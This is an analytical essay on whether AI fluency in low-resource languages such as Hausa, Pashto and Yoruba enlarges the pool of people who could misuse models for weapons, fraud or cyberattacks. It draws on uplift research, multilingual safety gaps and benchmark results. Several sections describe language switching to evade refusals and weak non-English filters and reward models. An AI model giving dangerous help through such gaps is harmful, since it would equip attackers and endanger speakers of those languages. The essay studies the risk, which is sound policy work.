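# Does better AI support for low-resource languages widen the pool of people who could misuse it?

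## What the question is and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write and answer questions from very large collections of text. English dominates those collections, a few other languages have a fair share, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages barely appear. Models have therefore worked best in English and worst in languages with little text online. That gap is now closing. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages and found that translation quality still drops steeply for languages with little text, but that the drop shrinks with successive model releases.

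Suppose a model becomes fluent in Hausa or Pashto. Someone who reads only Hausa, and could get little from the technical literature or earlier models, can now ask detailed questions and understand the answers. Nearly everyone who does so will ask about schoolwork, crops, medicines or a letter from the tax office. But the model may also contain information relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Does fluency in a new language make dangerous help available to people who were held back by language? If so, how does that risk compare with the harm of leaving millions of speakers without good AI?

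### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training and testing AI, however many people speak it. A model learns vocabulary, grammar and facts from raw text, mostly web pages. Labelled data is text that people have marked up or written to shape a model's behaviour and check the result, such as questions paired with good answers, or dangerous requests paired with refusals. *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025), a white paper from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes languages such as Swahili and Burmese as short of both, and says the data they do have is often poor.

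A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. *HausaNLP* (Muhammad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) classes Hausa as low-resource, although it puts its speakers at about 120 million first-language and 80 million second-language, mainly in northern Nigeria and southern Niger. Speaker counts vary widely, and *AfrIFact* (2026) gives 77 million. It also reports that MADLAD, a large multilingual collection of web text, contains about 630 megabytes of Hausa, little enough to fit on one compact disc. *PashtoCorp* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Pashto has 60 million speakers in Afghanistan, Pakistan and the diaspora, but a Wikipedia of only about six million words.

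Burkert and colleagues compiled the figures below. They compare how many people speak each language, including as a second language, with the language's share of pages in a 2026 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06 |
| French | 310 | 4.61 |
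| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |

The software that sorts pages by language probably misses some text in non-Latin scripts, so Tamil's true share may be higher. That would not explain the shortage of pages in Tagalog, which uses the Latin alphabet and has about 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic but roughly a quarter as many pages. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the Philippine web being largely in English. If that is right, many Tagalog speakers already read and write English online, and a shortage of text in their language does not mean that they are short of information. The label "low-resource" describes how much text a language has on the web, but the risk argument depends on whether its speakers lack other ways to learn things.

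Researchers have not settled which languages count as low-resource. One common convention includes any language that makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, point out that this puts Swahili in the bottom group with Hausa, while other researchers treat Swahili as a middle case because it has more curated datasets. Classifications of Bengali, which has about 285 million speakers but less than 0.5% of web content, also differ. Roy and Roy (2026), in *Structural Silence*, describe it as badly underserved, while Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, place it in their middle tier. Even the languages with the least data differ widely in how much text they have. *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) found about 40 times as much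 text for Hausa as for Fongbe, a language of Benin. A result for Swahili or Bengali is therefore weak evidence about Fongbe.

In what follows, a major language is one such as English, Chinese, French or Spanish, in which technical literature and training data are plentiful.

### Hazardous knowledge and uplift

Hazardous knowledge is information that could materially help someone cause grave harm, for example with biological or chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Hospital laboratories need microbiology, and network administrators need to know how intruders get in. Developers therefore cannot remove whole subjects from their models without making the models worse for legitimate users.

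Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Uplift matters more for judging risk than what the model knows. The baseline is the level a person can reach without the model, usually with web search. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and counts only the gain that the model itself causes in someone who is not an expert. Its study divided participants into three groups. One planned without a model throughout, another had a model from the start, and the third planned without a model and then used one to revise the plan. Comparing the groups separates the model's contribution from what people could manage without it. Many such studies recruit novices, meaning people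 with little or no training in the field tested.

The baseline depends on which languages a person reads. A web search in English returns textbooks, papers and forum threads on almost any topic. The same search in Hausa returns far less, so a person who reads only Hausa has a lower baseline, and a model that answers in Hausa may help them more than an English-language model helps an English reader.

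A person can gain a lot of uplift and still not be dangerous. On an invented test marked out of 100, an English reader scores 40 with web search and 55 with a model, an uplift of 15. A Hausa reader scores 10 with web search and 35 with a model, an uplift of 25. The Hausa reader gains more but still scores lower with the model than the English reader does with web search. Uplift is alarming when it takes someone past the point at which serious harm becomes feasible, which is a good reason to fix that point before a study begins, as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* recommends.

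Measuring any of this for Hausa would require a Hausa baseline. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists web-search baselines in each target language among the work still to do (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026).

### Safeguards and open-weight models

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also filter what users type and what the model answers, and monitor accounts for signs of misuse. All of these measures depend on language to some degree. Refusal training uses examples written in particular languages, filters have to recognise a dangerous request in whatever language it arrives, and staff who review a suspicious account have to be able to read it or trust a translation. A product may behave less safely in one language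 than in another because of the model, the filters around it, or both, so the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to examine the model and the finished product separately.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download. Its developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies or control their use, and the filters and account monitoring on the developer's own servers do not cover them. Other people can also train the model in new languages. Meta's report on its open-weight Llama 3 gave the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output, for eight languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reports that other developers then adapted the model for Indonesian, which was not among the eight.

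### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Better AI support for a language could increase misuse through new users, language switching, or the targeting of people who speak it. People arguing about this question often shift from one of these to another.

The question is about newly enabled people, meaning those who could not get effective help from AI or from other sources until a model worked well in their language. A Hausa speaker who learned to read French at school is not newly enabled, and one who manages with a translation app or a bilingual cousin may not be either. National statistics are at best a rough guide to who qualifies. For example, Misra and colleagues class Benin and Chad as high-resource-language countries based on each country's dominant national language, though both have Hausa-speaking communities. A newly enabled person becomes a misuser only if they also want to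 do serious harm and the safeguards fail to stop them.

Language switching involves a different kind of person, who can already use a model in English or another language it handles well, and who moves to a less-tested language hoping that its safeguards are weaker. A refusal had blocked them, and they need no connection with the community that speaks the language. If switching works, it makes existing misusers more effective but doesn't increase their number. Better language support could even reduce the problem if developers extend refusal training and filters along with fluency.

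Targeting is misuse in which the speakers of a language are the victims. A fraud ring with no Pashto speakers can use a fluent model to write convincing Pashto messages, and a security service can use one to sift through Pashto conversations. Both groups existed before the model supported Pashto, but now they can reach more people. Rahman, who assembled 1.25 billion words of Pashto to help developers build better tools, warns against using the collection to identify or surveil Pashto speakers, because many of them live in regions affected by conflict.

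Only the arrival of new users enlarges the pool of people who could misuse AI. The effects can overlap. For example, a Hausa speaker who uses a model newly fluent in Hausa to cheat neighbours is both a new misuser and a case of targeting. But the effects require different evidence and different remedies. If a model refuses fewer dangerous requests in Swahili than in English, that is evidence about switching, but not about how many Swahili speakers previously had no source of help. A wave of scam messages in Hausa would suggest targeting, but the senders could be anywhere. Withholding a language would deny help to all new users, including harmless ones, while better safeguards in that language would address switching without excluding anyone.

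### Why hazard tests and safety research were mostly in English

While models were weak in Hausa, there was little reason to ask what someone could do with one in Hausa. Developers tested for dangerous capabilities in English, because their models were strongest in it and they had testers who spoke it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, tests of weapons-related and advanced cyber capabilities remain especially concentrated in English, and most multilingual safety benchmarks of any kind cover between 10 and 20 languages. The Forum is concerned because people who intend harm do not all work in English, and because some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages, so an English-only test may understate what a model can supply.

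Yong and colleagues provide the best count of the imbalance between English and other languages in published research on language model safety. They searched papers from 2020 to 2024 in the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language technology, and recorded which languages each safety paper studied. Of the safety papers from 2020, six studied only English and one included another language. In 2024 the figures were 118 and 35.

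Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap between English-only research and research on other languages. The gap grew from 5 papers to 83, but it hardly widened as a proportion. English-only work made up six out of seven papers in 2020 and about 77% in 2024, a difference that means little because there were so few papers in the early years. Research on other languages grew roughly in step with the field and never caught up.

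Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Smaller languages appeared mostly in broad comparisons. Afrikaans, for example, was in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied. The survey also examined companies' published system reports for 24 leading models. Twenty of the models offered wide multilingual support, but only five reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

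The survey excludes machine-learning conferences and companies' unpublished work, and it stops at the end of 2024. Yong and colleagues chose its venues because they expected them to be the most linguistically diverse, so a wider search might well have found an even larger English share. Much of the work they counted concerns offensive language, bias or factual errors and has little to do with weapons. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) still describes the field as disproportionately English, but it cites this same survey rather than a new count.

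Including a language in a benchmark also doesn't guarantee good data in that language. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 safety datasets for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French, and found that some material described by its makers as native-written came from machine-translated English. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in either African language. In one project that put Hausa and Swahili through identical steps, only the Swahili translations met the project's own quality threshold.

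Weapons-related tests are even harder to extend to new languages. Each language requires native speakers who are also experts in the relevant science, and the Frontier Model Forum reports that they are scarce. The test questions can contain hazardous knowledge, and export-control law may restrict who can read them, so a developer cannot just send them to a translation agency.

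## The main positions and where they disagree

So few weapons-related tests exist outside English that no existing result can settle the question. People argue instead from what they know about search engines, past attacks, safety training, or living with little information in their own language. Some think better language support adds new misusers, while others think a language barrier rarely stops an attacker. Others think the danger comes from models that are fluent in a language but lack matching safeguards in it, and still others think that denying speakers this support does more harm than misuse would. Many people hold more than one of these views.

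### Language support adds new misusers

A 2024 essay in TIME made this case. It was written by Hamza Chaudhry, then US policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, according to *New $4 million grants program!*, an institute newsletter from that summer.

Chaudhry cited studies by OpenAI and RAND, an American policy research organisation, which found that the chatbots of the time were no better than a search engine at helping someone make a biological weapon. He pointed out that such studies had hardly tested any language but English, although most Western efforts against non-state groups, such as terrorist organisations, focus on regions where English is rarely a first language.

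The rest of Chaudhry's argument is that people who read no major language start from a lower baseline. Someone who reads only Pashto can search the small amount of material published in Pashto, or translate a question into English, search, and translate the results back, losing some of the meaning. A chatbot replaces this with one exchange in Pashto, so the finding that chatbots added nothing to a search engine may not hold for a Pashto reader. Chaudhry said explicitly that he did not expect answers in Pashto, Arabic or Russian to be more dangerous than answers in English. He did not say how large the gain from a chatbot would be.

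His reasoning also implies a limit on how much such groups can gain. He wrote that a fluent model makes them as good as if they spoke fluent English, so if English readers with a chatbot cannot make a biological weapon, Pashto readers with the same chatbot cannot either. On the evidence Chaudhry had in 2024, a fluent model would have given a Pashto reader roughly what more than a billion English speakers could already get from a search engine. The worry becomes more serious as models come to offer English readers more than a search engine does, because people whose languages become well supported then get that extra help too.

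Chaudhry's other example is spearphishing, which requires no laboratory. It means sending a deceptive message to a particular person to get money or information out of them. Broken English used to be a warning sign, but a fraudster who knows no English can now type a request in their own language and get a fluent English message. Language was the skill this person lacked, so the claim that fluency adds new misusers is more convincing for fraud than for weapons.

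The risk may also depend on where a language's speakers live. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an answer that is low-risk in one country may be of real help to an attacker in a country with weak controls on biological materials. If the speakers of a newly supported language live in such a country, the language barrier may have partly made up for those weak controls.

Chaudhry asked for tests in more languages, and for immigrants and people in the Global South to take part in the work. He did not propose withholding AI support for any language. Much of his essay is about how misinformation harms non-English speakers.

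The best reply to him is that the baseline he described was out of date. He noted himself that GPT-4 translated better than Google Translate in dozens of languages. A person who can get a decent translation of an English web page already has most of what an English search engine offers over a Pashto one, and a newly fluent chatbot can add only the rest. Of the three languages he named, only Pashto is low-resource, and Russian has a large technical literature of its own. For serious weapons, his argument depends on newly enabled people who could carry out difficult technical work once they understood the instructions. Such people may exist, but they are far fewer than Pashto speakers.

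### Language is rarely what stops an attacker

This view is an inference from a broader argument. Its evidence comes from work on skill, materials and intent, and applying it to language requires a small further inference that the people who did that work didn't make themselves.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs, is the usual example. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, points out that the cult recruited some of Japan's brightest graduates and had hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers. When its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, they killed 13 people, far fewer than they had hoped. The cult had scientists who could read a major language, so a shortage of readable text was not what held it back.

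The fear that amateurs could cause serious harm also predates chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, treats the idea that hobbyist biology would equip bioterrorists as a myth, and quotes predictions of home laboratories and commercial kits from as early as 2003. AI leaves some of the old obstacles in place. The Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats* notes that a language model cannot obtain a biological agent or physically build a delivery system.

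Critics of studies that recruit novices think that, as models improve, trained people will get dangerous help from AI well before untrained people do. A trained biologist knows what to ask, notices when an answer is wrong and can recognize a good result. Someone with partial training may need help with only one step, while a novice needs help with every step, including some they have never heard of, and also needs the manual skill to carry out the advice.

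This means that by the time a study shows novices succeeding, people with some training may have had the same help for a long while, so a developer who waits for that result before tightening safeguards will be late. Some past cases support the critics. People with graduate degrees ran Aum's weapons programme, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior biodefence researcher. Researchers test novices partly because they are easier to divide at random into comparable groups than experts, who may range from a scientist three years past a doctorate to a professor with twenty years in the laboratory. A study of experts can get round this problem by giving each person two matched tasks, one with a model and one without, and comparing the two results.

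On this view, people with enough training to get dangerous help from AI early can usually read a major language, because universities and scientific journals mostly use them. They could use the best models before those models supported Hausa. The people who gain access through Hausa support are mostly untrained, and so would be the last to get dangerous help.

A little evidence suggests that people who know English use AI in English rather than wait for better support in their own language. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) found that nearly half of the multilingual writers it surveyed used AI only in English, and that 60% of that group had never tried another language. In a practical exercise, though, only 10 of 36 participants began in English when the task called for another language. Professional writers are an unusual group, and a survey of multilingual people cannot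 show what monolingual people would do. The survey does suggest that supporting a new language adds fewer new users than its number of speakers implies.

One objection to the expert-first argument is that untrained people far outnumber experts, so even a very low chance of success for each of them could outweigh the better chances of a few experts. Suppose that one person in a million would kill on a vast scale if they could. A country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, while its 200,000 holders of biology doctorates would include, on average, 0.2. Defenders of the argument answer that some experts have attacked, and that a skilled attacker does more damage per attempt. Both points are fair, but neither shows that novices pose no danger. The argument is about who gains first, so it gives a reason to expect a delay before novices gain too. The length of that delay depends on how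 fast models take over the skilled parts of the work, and the Center for Security Policy Studies thinks they already help with troubleshooting, which used to be among the hard parts.

The expert-first argument can also count against the conclusion about language. If the person to worry about has some training and lacks one particular thing, that thing could be a language. For example, a laboratory technician who trained in Pashto might handle equipment well but be unable to follow a protocol in English. A model fluent in Pashto would remove the kind of single obstacle that the critics describe. How many such people exist is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between countries that teach science in English and those that teach it in the local language.

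### The danger is fluency without matching safeguards

On this view, a new language is a problem only if developers make a model capable in it without also making it safe. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue that speakers of low-resource languages face two failures at once. Models produce harmful material in those languages that they would refuse in English, and they also follow ordinary instructions less well and turn down harmless requests.

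Lucas and colleagues trace much of this to a standard step in training. Developers build a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Lucas and colleagues report that in low-resource languages, reward models pick the better answer 49–50% of the time, no better than chance. Safety training based on those scores teaches the chatbot very little about what to refuse in those languages. More of the same training would not fix this, so Lucas and colleagues want developers to introduce safety material earlier, in pre-training, when a model learns from raw text. They also want speakers of each language to help define what counts as harmful in matters such as caste slurs, but think instructions for weapons should be off limits everywhere.

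Lucas and colleagues consider two easier remedies and reject both. The first is to wait, on the theory that bigger models will be safer in every language. They reply that developers who measure safety mainly in English will see progress mainly in English. The second is to translate each request into English and run the English filters on the translation. They object that this adds cost and delay, and that translation removes the local context that makes a remark harmful. The objection about context is strong for hate speech but much weaker for weapons. Whether a phrase is an insult in Javanese may depend on an idiom that English lacks, but a question about a dangerous chemical means much the same in any language. Translated filters might therefore work better against the most serious misuse than against the harms that Lucas and colleagues mostly discuss.

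Their evidence is also weaker than their review of 207 studies suggests. They acknowledge that the central figures come mainly from one 2024 study and need independent replication. The paper opens with an example of GPT-5 producing ethnic slurs in Javanese, but it cites a study that predates GPT-5 and later attributes the same behaviour to GPT-4.

Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned about language switching and recommends a minimum level of safety even for languages that get little other testing. Onuoha and colleagues worry that when a developer reports having evaluated a model in many languages, readers falsely assume that each language was examined about as closely as English. The audit of Hausa, Swahili and French data undermines that assumption. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026) describes most current models as multilingual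 by accident, because their training text happened to include other languages. Such a model behaves like a collection of separate systems, one for each language, with different abilities and failures. This matters more when the model can act on a user's behalf, for instance by running software, because a failure then leads to an action and not just to bad text.

Measurements differ on how much weaker safeguards are outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise by several governments' AI safety institutes, found that they lag only slightly, with the weakest results against deliberate attempts to defeat them. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a remaining gap in one open-weight model but could not determine how much came from poor translation or mistaken grading. It also warns that such tests can measure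 capability instead of safety. A model that barely understands Yoruba may look safe because it misses the point of a dangerous request, or unsafe because it doesn't recognise the request as dangerous. Either way, its answer may be useless. As the model's Yoruba improves, any remaining unsafe answers become more useful.

Someone who accepts Chaudhry's argument would still see a risk if safeguards worked equally well in every language. English safeguards sometimes fail, so a model that is exactly as safe in Hausa as in English would sometimes answer dangerous requests in Hausa too. Equal safeguards remove the incentive to switch languages, but people who can use the model only because of better language support would have the same chance of getting dangerous help as everyone else. Equal safeguards also do little about open-weight models.

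A different objection concerns the filters themselves. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that makers of new moderation tools advertise coverage of 17 or even 119 languages but rely heavily on machine-translated English safety data. Independent tests have found such tools weak, particularly where harm is implied rather than stated. A weak filter can let a real threat through and block a pharmacist's question. Lucas and colleagues share this concern, and count false refusals as a safety failure. They also point out that at least 22 countries require automated moderation of online speech, which makes a crude filter useful for censorship. Anyone who calls for more safeguards in Hausa therefore has to say how good those safeguards must be to do more good than harm.

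### Leaving speakers out does more harm

The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* sets out a joint commitment with about 60 signatories. They aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people, whose languages today's models serve poorly, to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. They reason that the information farmers, teachers, students and health workers need already exists but does not reach them because the tools that carry it do not work in their languages. In their view, the technology is no longer the obstacle, and somebody now has to decide to collect the data, with consent, and build on it.

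The commitment's signatories include Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages; Lelapa, a South African company; and Deep Learning Indaba, which organises machine-learning researchers across Africa. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they at least see no contradiction between widening access and guarding against misuse. The commitment's safety provisions concern privacy, consent and communities' control over their own data. It does not compare the harm of exclusion with the harm of misuse, so the view that exclusion is the greater harm is an inference from what the signatories have chosen to do.

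Some researchers see reasons beyond usefulness to support low-resource languages. Bonaventure Dossou, a computer scientist from Benin, grew up with no Wikipedia pages in Fon, also called Fongbe, and no translation program to help him talk with his mother in French, the language he speaks better. In *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages*, a 2024 article in The Atlantic, he says that when software treats a person's name as an error, "it robs us of our personhood". Someone who feels this way will not be satisfied by the argument that Fon speakers can get by in French.

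Exclusion can also mean having no say in the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how the safety institutes divided the work in their joint exercise. The institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide that annotators followed. Kenya annotated and analysed the Swahili answers. Kenyan staff could find failures within that scheme, such as answers that gave partial harmful instructions after a disclaimer, but the scheme did not come from a Kenyan list of priorities. The paper concludes that risks specific to African uses of AI will stay underrepresented in safety testing until African institutions can choose what to test.

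Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, combine this view with the demand for better safeguards. They welcome the voluntary commitment to multilingual testing that developers made in New Delhi in February 2026, but fear that it could become a formality. For example, tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a health test translated from English may omit questions about what Indian users most need to know. They want local experts and speakers to write the tests, and they want evaluators to be independent of the companies.

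A sceptic can accept all of this and still point out that the same people may be the ones harmed by misuse. Chaudhry, who described himself as coming from the Global South, said in a comment quoted in the Future of Life Institute's newsletter that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are most dangerous for countries with young institutions and few resources. On that reasoning, concern for the people AI has neglected is a reason to be careful about how it reaches them. The size of the benefit is also open to dispute. The commitment acknowledges that people need electricity, a connection and a cheap device before a Hausa model can help them, so if a release came a year late, far fewer than 3.4 billion people would lose something immediately. Showing that most people would benefit also does not address a worry about one very rare and very large harm.

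### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the factual dispute is about how many people a new language adds to those able to do serious harm. The estimate is the product of four factors: the number of people newly able to use the model, the share of them who want to do such harm, the chance that safeguards fail to stop them, and the chance that the model's help makes serious harm newly feasible for them.

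An example with invented numbers shows why estimates differ. If 20 million people gain access and one in a million intends misuse, 20 people have that intent. If safeguards fail for half of them, 10 can get the model's help. If that help is enough to make one in a thousand of those 10 dangerous, supporting the language adds an average of 0.01 dangerous people. If it is enough for one in ten, it adds one. This last fraction is the hardest to measure and can change the answer a hundredfold, which is why much of the argument about language support is about uplift.

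Chaudhry's critics mostly dispute the first number, because they think few people lack every other route to information. Those who stress skill and materials dispute the last number, and Lucas and colleagues focus on how often safeguards fail. None of these numbers is fixed. Better Hausa support, for example, raises two of them, because it enables more people and gives each of them more help. A single answer for "misuse" would also hide the difference between fraud and biological weapons. The last number is much higher for fraud, since a convincing message may be all the crime requires, but each success does far less harm.

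Past cases are one way to estimate the numbers that nobody has measured. Aum Shinrikyo's limited success, and the case *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* makes against predictions about hobbyist biology, suggest that information spreads more easily than the ability to use it. But an AI model may be able to help diagnose a failed attempt, which a textbook cannot do. How well the old cases apply depends on how much of an attacker's difficulty came from having no one to ask.

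People who agreed on all the numbers would still disagree morally, partly over how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against near-certain losses that are modest for each person but spread over millions. Someone who gives great weight to the worst case may accept years of delay in language support for a small reduction in risk, while someone more concerned about clinics that can't explain a prescription in a patient's language will not.

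The disagreement is also about fairness. English speakers are a far larger pool of possible misusers than the speakers of any low-resource language. They have had the best models for years, and none of the people discussed here suggests taking those models away. If that risk is tolerable, a Hausa speaker can reasonably ask why the risk from Hausa speakers is not. A defender of caution could reply that preventing a new risk is easier than withdrawing a tool that people already depend on. That reply may justify a short delay while developers improve their safeguards, but it would be hard to justify a delay of many years this way.

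## How well models now work in low-resource languages

How many people a model newly enables depends first on how much it can do in their language. Until recently, models could do little in low-resource languages. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 26.1% in Hausa and 6.1% in Amharic, according to OpenAI's system card (a developer's report on a model and its tests) for GPT-4o, a newer model from 2024. *IrokoBench* (2024), a set of human-translated tests in 16 languages from across Africa, found a sharp drop from English in every model it covered. In May 2025, *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues) still described a large gap between a small group of dominant languages and the rest. By November 2026, the best models had almost closed that gap on some tests, even in Swahili and Yoruba.

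### How a model gains a language

A model learns from text in all its languages with one set of parameters, and much of what it learns does not depend on the language of the source. If it was trained on many English pages about vaccines, and on enough Yoruba to connect Yoruba words with the same ideas, it can explain vaccines in Yoruba even if its training data included hardly any Yoruba pages about them. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. It applies to hazardous knowledge too, so a model may be able to discuss a dangerous subject in a language in which nobody has written about it.

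A model can contain knowledge that it fails to use when questioned in a low-resource language. In *BYOL* ("Bring Your Own Language"), Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) built a translation system for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, and used it to put test questions to a model through English. Accuracy was about 14% higher than when they asked directly in Inuktitut. They recommend translating through English for languages with fewer than about five million words of usable web text, because a model trained on so little produces gibberish. This approach needs a good translation system, though, because any mistranslation carries through to the answer.

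For languages with between five million and two billion words, they train an existing open-weight model further. One of their examples is Chichewa, an everyday language in Malawi, where they say fewer than 4% of people speak English. They started with Google's Gemma 3, which already had some Chichewa, and trained it on about 433 million tokens (words and pieces of words). A third was Chichewa text from the web that another model had cleaned up, a third was English educational text machine-translated into Chichewa, and the rest was English, to preserve the model's English. They then trained it on sample questions and answers in both languages.

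The last step is arithmetic. Call the original model's parameters G, those of Google's instruction-following version I, and those of the Chichewa version C. The finished model is

G + a(I − G) + b(C − G)

The first bracket is the change from instruction training, and the second is the change from Chichewa training. The numbers a and b set how much of each change to add. The sum works because both versions started from the same G, and it requires no further training.

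Before further training, the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 averaged 40 out of 100 on a range of Chichewa tests. Training on real Chichewa web text alone, before any cleaning, raised the average to 49, and training on the full mixture raised it to 52, so about three-quarters of the gain came from Chichewa that was already online. The English average did not fall.

Fluency improved far more than knowledge. The score for translating English into Chichewa rose from 23 to 49, while the score on general-knowledge questions rose only from 51 to 55. We would expect this if the model already had most of the facts it would end up with and mainly lacked the language. Human translators prepared both tests, but software translated most of the others and much of the training text. Part of the rise in the overall average may therefore come from the model learning the software's style.

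A larger Gemma 3 model, with 12 billion parameters, scored 61 on the same Chichewa knowledge questions with no extra training. Switching to this stronger general model improved scores more than giving the small model extra training in Chichewa.

### Scores close to English

The clearest recent figures come from Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers. They are based on Global-MMLU, which extends a widely used English test to 42 languages. The test has multiple-choice questions on dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Anthropic publishes results for 15 of the languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. In November 2026 its strongest listed model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, which is spoken mainly in south-western Nigeria. The small Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 94.0% and 87.0% in the same two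 languages.

The scores were very different a year earlier. In October 2025, Anthropic listed Yoruba scores between 46.1% and 78.9%, depending on the model. The table compares the weakest and strongest models from each version of the page.

| Language | Haiku 3.5 (2025 page) | Opus 4 (2025 page) | Haiku 5.5 (2026 page) | Fable 5.2 (2026 page) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
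| Hindi | 80.1 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| Bengali | 72.9 | 95.2 | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| Swahili | 64.7 | 89.5 | 94.0 | 99.2 |
| Yoruba | 46.1 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 98.5 |

The two pages used different tests, so some of the change from 2025 to 2026 may reflect the questions rather than the models. The 2025 questions were professionally translated into 14 languages. But within each page, where the test is constant, stronger models' performance still drops less outside English, and the languages that were furthest behind gain most. On the 2025 page, Yoruba rises from 46.1% for the weakest model to 78.9% for the strongest, while Spanish rises by less than four points. On the 2026 page, Yoruba rises from 87.0% to 98.5%, and Spanish by less than two points.

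The oldest Yoruba figure, 46.1% of the English score, may reflect almost no usable ability. At that level, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly in English would get about 37% right in Yoruba, on a test where guessing gets 25% right. The exact size of Fable 5.2's 1.5% shortfall in Yoruba from its English score means little, because Anthropic leaves out questions that went unanswered or that its safety filters blocked, and these make up to 1.7% of the questions behind any score.

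The nearest equivalent for Google and OpenAI comes from an independent tester, Artificial Analysis. Its *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* uses a shorter version of the test in 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro leads it with an average of 93.2%. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis gave it 95% in English and 94% in Hindi. OpenAI's best scores were 94% in English, from GPT-5.1, and 91% in Hindi, from GPT-5. Gemini 3.1 Pro also ranked first in Yoruba and Burmese, but neither its rank nor its average shows how far those languages trail English. A model with 95% in fifteen languages and 66% in the sixteenth would also average 93.2%. Google and OpenAI have both since released stronger models, which probably do better.

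Open-weight models have improved quickly too. Google DeepMind reports that the largest version of Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, averages 88.4% on MMMLU, another multilingual version of the same English test. The largest Gemma 3 scored 70.7%. A Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, less than half the size of that older model, scores 83.4%. NVIDIA, which also distributes Gemma 4, says the model's training data covers more than 140 languages, but the model may write many of them badly.

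Model rankings in one language can also differ from the usual ones. On the Armenian tasks in *ArmBench-LLM 1.0*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash came first with 0.635 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro second with 0.617. The open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.577. It runs on a machine with a single graphics processor but comfortably beat models with more than 600 billion parameters, including the open-weight GLM-5. Someone who knows which model to download therefore no longer needs a company's servers to use a capable model in Armenian.

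### Languages outside the tables

Global-MMLU covers 42 languages, about 0.6% of the world's 7,000. Yoruba ranks last among the 15 languages that Anthropic lists, but it has far more text than most African languages. Zamir and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 languages have enough text online to make a real difference to how models learn. Counting languages exaggerates how many people are left out, since many of the missing languages have few speakers. But Saraiki, spoken mainly in Pakistan, and Kituba, spoken in central Africa, each have millions of speakers and very little text.

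In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) ask which African languages researchers could add to safety tests. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but only 53 have an active Wikipedia. African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in one large collection of non-English web text. Azime and colleagues ranked 58 languages by available text, test results, number of speakers and national AI policies. They placed all other African languages in the bottom category, "foundational support needed".

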